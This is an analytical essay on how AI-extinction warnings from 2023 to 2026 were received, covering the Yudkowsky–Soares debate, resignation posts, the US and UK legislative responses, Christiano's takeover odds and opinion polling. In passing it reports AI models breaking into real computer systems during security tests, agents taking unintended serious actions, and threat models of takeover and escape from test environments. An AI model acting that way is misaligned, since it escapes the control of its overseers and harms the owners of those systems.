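Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction because they think current training methods give AI systems goals alien to ours. Barnett and colleagues reply that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train AI to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say this reasoning could explain away anything. They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the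 office plans to poison everyone, which nobody takes seriously without specific evidence.

The critics are fair to ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, which doesn't require seeing a murderous superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave well. The comparison with cookies is weaker, because people have long experience with colleagues and none with superintelligence.

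The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people were still alive years later. But nobody can run that test safely, and because the claim is conditional, the passage of time alone cannot count against it. A commenter on the essay correctly adds that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before anyone has built them, but the public must then judge a difficult argument without any record of success or failure to help them.

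Barnett and colleagues' own view is not much easier to test. They expect AI to become powerful gradually, so that people can notice problems and fix them along the way. Years without a catastrophe do little to confirm this, because most years would also pass without one if Yudkowsky and Soares were right and nobody had yet built a superintelligence.

New evidence doesn't settle the dispute when neither side has said beforehand what it expects. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Soares could call this a sign that AI ignores the limits people set for it, while Barnett could see the kind of fault that engineers find and repair.

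Rode's advice to climate scientists would help both sides. He says people who want others to believe their big predictions must first show that they can make small ones. Fischbeck adds that scientists should forecast many things regularly and state their uncertainty, so that the public can learn how accurate each forecaster is. An AI scientist could publish, every January, the chance that a model will break out of a test environment that year, and then publish her score in December. If she gives a 20% chance to each of ten such events and two of them happen, listeners will have some reason to trust her when she gives a 20% chance to something much worse.

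## AI warnings from 2023 to 2026 and the response to each

Hardly any scientists who warn about AI have a published forecasting record of this kind, so audiences have had to judge them by their words, their jobs and whatever else was in the news.

### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and other executives signed it alongside many scientists, warning of losing "control of our civilization." No laboratory paused. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an essay for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that none of the executives observed the moratorium they had requested. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months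 after signing. This made the scientists who had signed in good faith look as if they had helped with a publicity exercise.

The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field.

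The signatories gave no probability, date or remedy. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign honestly. This makes the sentence hard to attack as exaggeration and impossible to disprove by waiting. It also left readers to guess how worried each signatory was.

Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. But in April 2024 he said he "actually" thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The two estimates may not cover the same period. If they do, the figure he would give governments greatly understates his view of the risk.

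Politicians quickly took up the May extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech that September. In November Britain hosted the Bletchley Park summit and opened what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute has long outlasted the excitement of 2023, much as Downs would have predicted. The statement was not the only cause, though, because the government had announced the task force that became the institute a month before the statement came out.

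### The book

The 2023 signatories settled on a sentence that people with very different views could accept. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares instead published the strongest claim they believed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The title has no date, but in *The Problem*, which they had co-written earlier, the two would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Their forecast would therefore not start to look wrong until about 2045. This protects them from the kind of missed date that hurt Ehrlich, but it also means that listeners have nothing to check for a long time.

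Reviewers argued mostly about whether the book was right, and much less about whether its authors believed what they wrote. *New Scientist* ran its review under a headline that began "No, AI isn't going to kill us all," while *The Guardian*'s reviewer took the argument seriously. People who follow the field closely were just as divided. Mowshowitz wanted only to add a "probably," while Barnett and colleagues thought no evidence could count against the argument.

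Soares reported at the time that members of Congress would praise the book in private but not in public. A year later, politicians in two countries were openly proposing roughly what it asks for. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a similar ban two weeks earlier. Nobody has shown that the book led to either bill, and the summer's hacking incidents gave politicians plenty of other reasons to act. But campaigners who told Soares that talk of extinction would shut them out of politics seem to have been too pessimistic.

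### Three resignations

Several researchers who left AI companies over safety have posted similar complaints on the same platform, which allows a rough comparison. Lichtenberg collected the view counts for two of those in the table, and Coxon's comes from Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

| Who left | Company and date | Typical words | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
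| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 115 million in about two days |

Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's. Fortune (2026) carried a report that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight," but views don't equal people, since one person who opens a post three times can be counted three times.

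Leike's complaint about shiny products was much milder than Coxon's warning that everyone may die, though Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical." Stronger words didn't reliably bring more viewers, since Sharma's warning was stronger than Leike's but drew about a sixth as many. Rank doesn't explain the viewer counts either, because Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, while Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months.

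Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Three Anthropic colleagues backed him, and one of them, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate." But Hubinger's estimate covered a full decade, so it doesn't confirm that people expect the danger by 2030. AI researchers also don't all share the fear to the same degree. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Even a 5% chance is enough to make Coxon's "could" true. At most, he overstated the date and how many of his colleagues accept it, and he may have heard things in private that justify both.

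Coxon's critics mostly attacked his motives. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, tagged it "AI fearmongering," and said in the full headline that the story had become "a lot more complicated." Coxon had expected some of this and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt." He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had accused its staff of not taking the stakes seriously, which would be unlikely to raise its share price.

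### Why one post spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger about data centres. He bases this on three separate sets of polls that found American opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71% of people opposed having one nearby, and most worried about their electricity bills.

His explanation fits Leike and Coxon better than it fits Sharma. Sharma posted in the month that opinion began to turn, yet he did worse than Leike had in 2024, when data centres were hardly a political issue. The theory also doesn't explain why someone angry about her electricity bill would share a post about extinction. Perhaps the anger made people more willing to believe that AI companies were reckless. Checking whether the people who shared the post lived near planned data centres would help test this.

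Public support from colleagues probably helped too. A company can usually imply that a former employee is bitter or misunderstood what he saw, but Anthropic could hardly do so after Hubinger, its head of alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Still, Hubinger may have replied because the post was already spreading, and without hourly view counts, nobody can tell how much of the audience came before the endorsements.

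As Garfinkle's article suggested, the recent hacking incidents had also given people a real example of the danger, whereas Leike and Sharma had no such example to cite.

Luck may also matter more than the size of the gap suggests. Suppose one million people initially see a post, and every 100 viewers bring in 90 more by sharing it. Those 90 bring in 81, and so on, until the total reaches 10 million. If sharing is 10% higher, so that every 100 viewers bring in 99, the total is ten times as large, at 100 million.

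Given this arithmetic, the retweet studies seem to support strong language a little more. If each moral-emotional word adds about 12% to sharing, one or two could make an enormous difference to a post that is already close to spreading without limit, though little difference to an ordinary post. But a celebrity's repost or a quiet news day could also add 10%, so a huge gap in views need not mean that the posts were very different.

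### What Congress did

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the resignation post got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation, which "a decade of hearings, forums, and vetoed bills" had failed to do.

The post certainly got senators talking about AI risk. Within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the risk "scary as hell." But *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. Senators seldom draft such a bill in two or three days, so they had probably begun before Coxon posted. Other members of Congress were already questioning Anthropic about the summer's incidents. In a letter from the Office of Rep.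 Casar, they called the company's unwillingness to give them information "deeply concerning."

The Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions Coxon's resignation as a reason for the growing alarm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

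The momentum had faded by 16 September, when Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut." That day Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat, for a bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems. The next day, The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* that the attempt had failed. On 29 September, three weeks after a bill had been expected within days, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the wider talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated.

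Congress returned to the subject after the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion on 4 December. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The toughest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

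None of the three has passed, but the White House has moved faster. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the administration in effect already requires its approval before such a model is released. It is unclear how much public alarm contributed to either measure.

### What Parliament did

British politicians were also debating the danger before Coxon resigned. In December 2025, MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 2025). In January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026).

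Ministers had also started to respond. On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs about AI agents that had taken serious actions nobody intended, including some at the government's AI Security Institute. The same day, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that the group ControlAI had drafted the ban that Alex Sobel would introduce the next day. On 8 September, Perrigo (2026) wrote about bills in both countries in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. News reports disagree on whether Coxon posted on the 7th or the 8th, but in either case ControlAI had drafted the ban before the post.

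Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. MLex had pointed out that such bills usually have little chance of passing without government support, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

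Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a broader AI law that month. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) presents the call as following a market panic over extinction, though committees normally spend months on their reports. The government kept its policy, restating in a written answer of 28 September that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

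Coxon's influence is clearest in the 19 November debate, the first on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who led it, cited "one engineer who recently left Anthropic" in calling for regulation (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

On 30 November, Burnham went further and proposed four international "guardrails." Two of them would require that people can step in when AI goes wrong and that independent experts can check developers' work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also promised to seek an agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

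*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript in which the prime minister cited as his sources the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He read out part of a letter the institute had just sent him, in which it wrote, "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said he did not want to alarm anybody.

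Of all these warnings, the institute's letter has the clearest link to a later government action, and it is also the most heavily qualified. This counts against the view that politicians respond only to strong language. However, the institute had advantages that Coxon lacked, since it is part of the government and the prime minister had asked for advice. A similarly qualified warning from a stranger on social media would probably not have got an answer from Downing Street.

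The guardrails are principles, with no penalties for ignoring them. Burnham's firmer commitments were a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. A bill to tighten cyber security rules is still going through Parliament, and none of these measures stops anyone from building a superintelligence.

### Christiano's three years

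Paul Christiano is harder to dismiss than most people who warn about AI because he helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, ran AI safety at a US government institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. When he supported Coxon in September, he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), and two months later he gave numbers.

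He gave several, and they are easy to mix up:

- a one in three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, reported by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*;
- about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*;
- close to a 50% chance of a takeover within three years if AI companies fail to act, reported by EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

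The figures are consistent if they rest on the same assumptions. A one in three chance of a sufficiently powerful AI and a 10% chance of takeover imply that such an AI would have about a 30% chance of taking over. The yearly risk would have to rise from 10% in the first year to about 25% in each of the next two for the total to reach 50% over three years, since 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.5. Christiano is therefore saying that the danger is growing quickly and that people can still reduce it.

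A careless retelling could turn any of these statements into hyperbole. His interview with Patel is titled roughly "AI could overthrow the government within 12 months", which describes what an AI might be able to do. By his figures, an AI is three times as likely to be able to do this as to do it. Dropping the condition from the 50% figure would be worse, because it would turn a warning about what happens if the companies do nothing into an unconditional prediction. EconoTimes kept the condition in its headline.

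Christiano's forecasts are also unusually easy to check. Suppose the listener from the earlier example is split evenly between believing him and believing that the risk is 1% a year. A quiet year would lower her belief in his 10% only to about 48%, while three quiet years would lower her belief in his 50% to about 34%. His forecasts assume that the companies carry on as they are. If the companies slow down, he can fairly say that the forecasts no longer apply, though critics may not accept that.

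Some fellow researchers welcomed the warning. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, called the interview "extraordinarily informative" and stressed that Christiano had described his dates as highly uncertain. But Häggström had written a week earlier that he already expected transformative AI sooner than before, so he did not need much persuading. Burnham's speech came two weeks after the interview and dealt with the same danger of AI improving itself without human control. The timing suggests that the interview may have influenced him, but Burnham did not name Christiano when he listed his sources.

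### Does alarm work as advertising?

In 2021 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and treats them as reasons for fear. Such criticism helps the company by supporting its claims about what the product can do. Marcus accuses people who said AGI was near of helping AI companies in this way. Kayser-Bril says the companies spread such fears on purpose.

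He contrasts AI executives with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he says, play up a future catastrophe to make present harms such as discrimination seem minor, and to suggest that only they can control what they have made. His evidence is a sequence of events. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. After the statements of 2023 came out, von der Leyen repeated the second one, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

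The sequence has other explanations. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which gave officials a good reason to worry about more powerful AI. France and Germany were lobbying for lighter rules to protect their own AI companies, a motive that didn't depend on fear of extinction. The rules also became stricter in one respect after the warnings. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 puts duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft did not. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing a useful story and going along with it.

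The American record also counts against his theory. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state laws, as one would expect if panic helped companies get rid of rules they disliked. But by December, all three bills under consideration left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift." Three months of alarm had made the proposals tougher, though they are still only proposals and the companies could weaken them.

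Investors are another possible audience for these warnings. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing one too, so both had a strong reason to seem powerful. Yet AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development. If talk of danger were good advertising, the shares might have risen. But a single day is weak evidence, and those investors may have feared slower sales more than they admired the technology. Nolan points out that both companies must also list their risks in a legal document for investors before selling shares. An executive who thinks extinction is possible may have to include that risk whether or not it attracts investors.

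The usual reply to the charge that the warnings are advertising is that the people giving them act against their own interests. Coxon gave up his shares. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Advertisers also rarely ask the authorities to restrict their product, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for binding rules that would slow every company down. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

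Some of the people making these requests gave up less than others. A rule that slows every company equally lets the leading company keep its lead, so an executive might want one for selfish reasons. Self-interest is a much harder explanation for leaving a company two months before a payout.

But a personal sacrifice rebuts only the charge about motives. Marcus can accept that Coxon is sincere and still argue that the resignation made Anthropic's product sound like the most powerful thing on Earth. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare investment in AI companies, or the rules that governments adopted, after loud warnings and after quiet periods, while controlling for how good the latest models were. Neither Marcus's argument nor Kayser-Bril's is based on such a study.

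### The milder version nobody posted

Coxon posted once, in September 2026, so his case can't show whether the phrase "gambling with our lives" helped or hurt him. There is no way to observe how people would have responded, given the same hacking incidents and the same replies from colleagues, if he had written only that he thought the risks were too high and had decided to leave.

Christiano's warnings come closest to allowing a comparison, because he gave a vague one in September and a precise one in November. But by November the models were better and people had heard two more months of news about AI, so those changes could explain any difference in the response. Comparing different speakers is no easier. The July letter had over 1,100 signatures, including those of Pachocki and some of Anthropic's founders, and it drew far less attention than one researcher's post. The letter was milder,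 but it also came earlier, made a technical request, and had no single person for reporters to interview.

People can therefore interpret the stalled Senate talks in the same two ways as California's failed bill, SB 1047. Those who favour blunt language can argue that without Coxon there would have been no momentum in the first place, while those who favour restraint can argue that the panic rushed senators into a draft they could not agree on.

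## Surveys of public concern and trust

Polls can show whether the public became more worried about AI, or less trusting, as the warnings grew louder, but they can't settle whether exaggeration helps or hurts the scientists giving those warnings. The most useful polls repeat the same question over several years, because a change in wording can affect the answers more than a year of news does. Our World in Data, a research site, says such polls are rare and most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time.

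### The same question over several years

Since 2016 the British polling firm YouGov has asked people to pick up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. The share of Britons who picked "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. About 15 months later, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, it was 17% (YouGov, 2023). AI was the only cause to gain, though it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

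The statement may have caused some of the jump, but ChatGPT also came out during those 15 months. Some Britons changed their minds about what could end humanity, but the share who expected extinction in their own lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

YouGov also asked whether the government should make plans for threats from robots and AI. About 27% said yes in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that rise came before ChatGPT and the two 2023 statements.

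In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans the extinction question, and 16% picked AI while 55% again picked nuclear war. The results can't extend the British series because they come from a different country, but they give no hint that two more years of warnings had brought concern about AI close to concern about nuclear war.

The longest American series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, and later surveys up to June 2026 found 51%, 50% and 52%. The share barely changed over those three years, although AI became much better and many more warnings appeared, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The question is about daily life, though, so it may miss fear of extinction.

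In a similar survey by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had been improving for two years before that. Scientists kept issuing warnings during those two years, so more warnings don't always go with more worry.

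YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the most relevant survey series. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

Concern didn't fall noticeably in either group, as it should have if years of warnings without a catastrophe had worn out people's patience. This is some evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but it is weak because few prominent AI scientists have made dated predictions of catastrophe that have already failed.

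One possible reason that only liberals became more worried is that they followed different media and heard more of the warnings. Another is party loyalty. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) mentions that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," and some conservatives may have adopted his view. If so, the effect of a warning depends partly on which politicians take it up, and scientists can do little to change that through their choice of words.

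### Polls after Coxon's resignation

American pollsters asked about extinction several times in the weeks after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity and 17% were almost certain of it.

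Much of the fear predated Coxon, although the "now" in that title suggests it was new. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. YouGov also found, well before the September warnings, that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. "Terrified" is also too strong. When YouGov (2026) let Americans choose words for their feelings about AI that spring, 54% chose "cautious," 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared."

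Other pollsters got much lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The table compares six American polls.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
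| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument | May to June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| YouGov | August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

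A person whose view never changes could give answers that fit both the top and the bottom of this table. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, Politico that the chance is moderate, and The Argument that extinction isn't likely. She could also name nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic to YouGov, rather than AI. The first two polls would count her as worried, and the last two would not.

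Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't on most people's minds, and that up to about a fifth choose "not sure" on some questions when it is an option. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, only about 2% gave no answer to the question about survival, so some of the 73% may have formed their opinion during the call.

The choice of respondents can also cause errors. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly recruited people and leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online. As a warning, Roser cites a volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample, 3% agreed. YouGov also polls volunteers, whom it selects and weights to match the population, so its trends are probably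 more reliable than its exact percentages.

Comparing polls with different wording can produce a false trend. Setting Yahoo/YouGov's 53% beside The Argument's 27%, for example, could suggest that belief in doom had halved in eight months. Different wording may also explain conflicting accounts of findings by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to communicate AI risk. Campaigners have quoted it as finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, yet its 2025 paper describes public concern as steady at about 60%. General concern could hold steady while one particular fear declined, but neither Pew's nor YouGov's repeated question shows anything like a halving. Without two readings that used the same wording, the reported fall is poor evidence that talk of extinction has backfired.

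One Quinnipiac question allows a direct comparison of opinion before and after Coxon's post. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't prove that the post had no effect, because someone newly afraid of extinction might still find AI useful at work. Also in September, YouGov reported rising worry in the United States, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and in Britain, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both pollsters may be right, if people came to see AI as more dangerous to the world but no worse for themselves.

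The September polls also show that people worry about more than rogue AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans feared AI would act on its own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. In the ABC News poll, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of AI causing extinction.

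### Concern is not priority

A person can tell a pollster they are concerned about an issue they otherwise never think about. Salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, is a better guide to how they will vote than stated concern.

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. About 2% of voters named AI and also thought it would probably end humanity, while a quarter thought it would but did not name it. Roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a top political issue. They may have thought extinction was far off, or that no politician could prevent it.

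That poll came before Coxon's post, but AI was still not voters' top concern after the weeks of alarm that followed. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported at the end of October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (2026) found in June that the most common concerns were the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%). When it asked about harm from AI, 81% mentioned the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, and 77% mentioned the use of their data without consent.

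In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Congress could stall despite this support partly because AI is a low priority for most voters, so a senator who blocks such a bill may lose very few votes.

How much an issue matters to voters can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but not how badly the Supreme Court's decision to end it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way.

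This weakens the case for exaggerating. Most people already express the kind of concern that a scientist tries to raise by overstating the probability or severity of a catastrophe. She has less reason to think that exaggerating will make them rank AI above everyday concerns such as rent. In the American and British message tests, extinction was the theme least likely to make people want to act.

### Trust in the people who warn

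In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. British attitudes are similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

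The public doesn't trust politicians much more. An AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. In 2023, 68% of Britons told YouGov they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it.

About three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and about as many share the fear that some of those leaders have voiced. This doesn't fit well with a simple model in which a warning's effect is its reach multiplied by belief in the speaker. Distrust may add to the fear, since someone who thinks reckless people are building AI has more reason to worry about it. A listener who wouldn't believe an executive if he called his product safe can also, for that same reason, believe him when he admits it is dangerous.

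These figures are a poor guide to trust in scientists. A university researcher has no shares to sell, so people may judge her differently from a chief executive. Employees such as Hubinger are in between, because the public might see them as experts or as company spokesmen, and a poll about "leaders of AI companies" can't show which. A single poll also can't show whether the warnings lowered trust, because the leaders may have been just as unpopular a year earlier.

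Politico's poll came close to asking whether people think the warnings are exaggerated. Only 26% thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that most of the public believes the leaders, but the other 74% could include people who had no opinion and people who thought the leaders were sincere but wrong.

A marketing stunt is also only one kind of exaggeration. A better poll would name a type of speaker, such as university scientists or campaigners, and ask separately whether those speakers believe what they say, whether they are right, and whether they sound more certain than they should.

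### What AI researchers think

Speakers often support their warnings by citing what AI researchers believe. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of those who answered gave 5% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in early January 2024 reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines overstated the severity, because the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. They also wrongly suggested that the researchers agreed, since a median of 5% means about half of them gave that figure or less.

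Critics think the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that some questions told researchers to assume somebody would eventually build a machine that could outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about this risk, and that she had written at length about the arguments against the risk.

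Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers responded. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median is lower than 5%. If busy senior researchers ignored the email, as the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell suspects, the 5% figure could be too high or too low.

Dietterich's most useful objection is that most of the researchers probably did not analyze the risk carefully. The survey is good evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but it does not measure the danger. A campaigner would be accurate in saying "half of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or more" but would exaggerate the certainty by saying "science puts the risk at 5%." The answers are also three years old, and AI has improved so much since then that researchers may well answer differently now.

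### What else changed at the same time

Suppose that surveys with the same wording and large random samples find 60% of people worried about AI in June and 68% in late September. The eight-point rise is real, but it doesn't show how much a warning in early September affected concern. If news about jobs and hacking would have raised the figure to 66% anyway, the warning added only two points. If the figure would have fallen to 57% without the warning, as people got used to AI, the warning added eleven.

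This is a serious problem for 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27%. Opposition to data centres was growing, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and companies kept releasing stronger models. The Gallup and Bentley survey, which found the large rise in negative views, took place in May, four months before Coxon posted.

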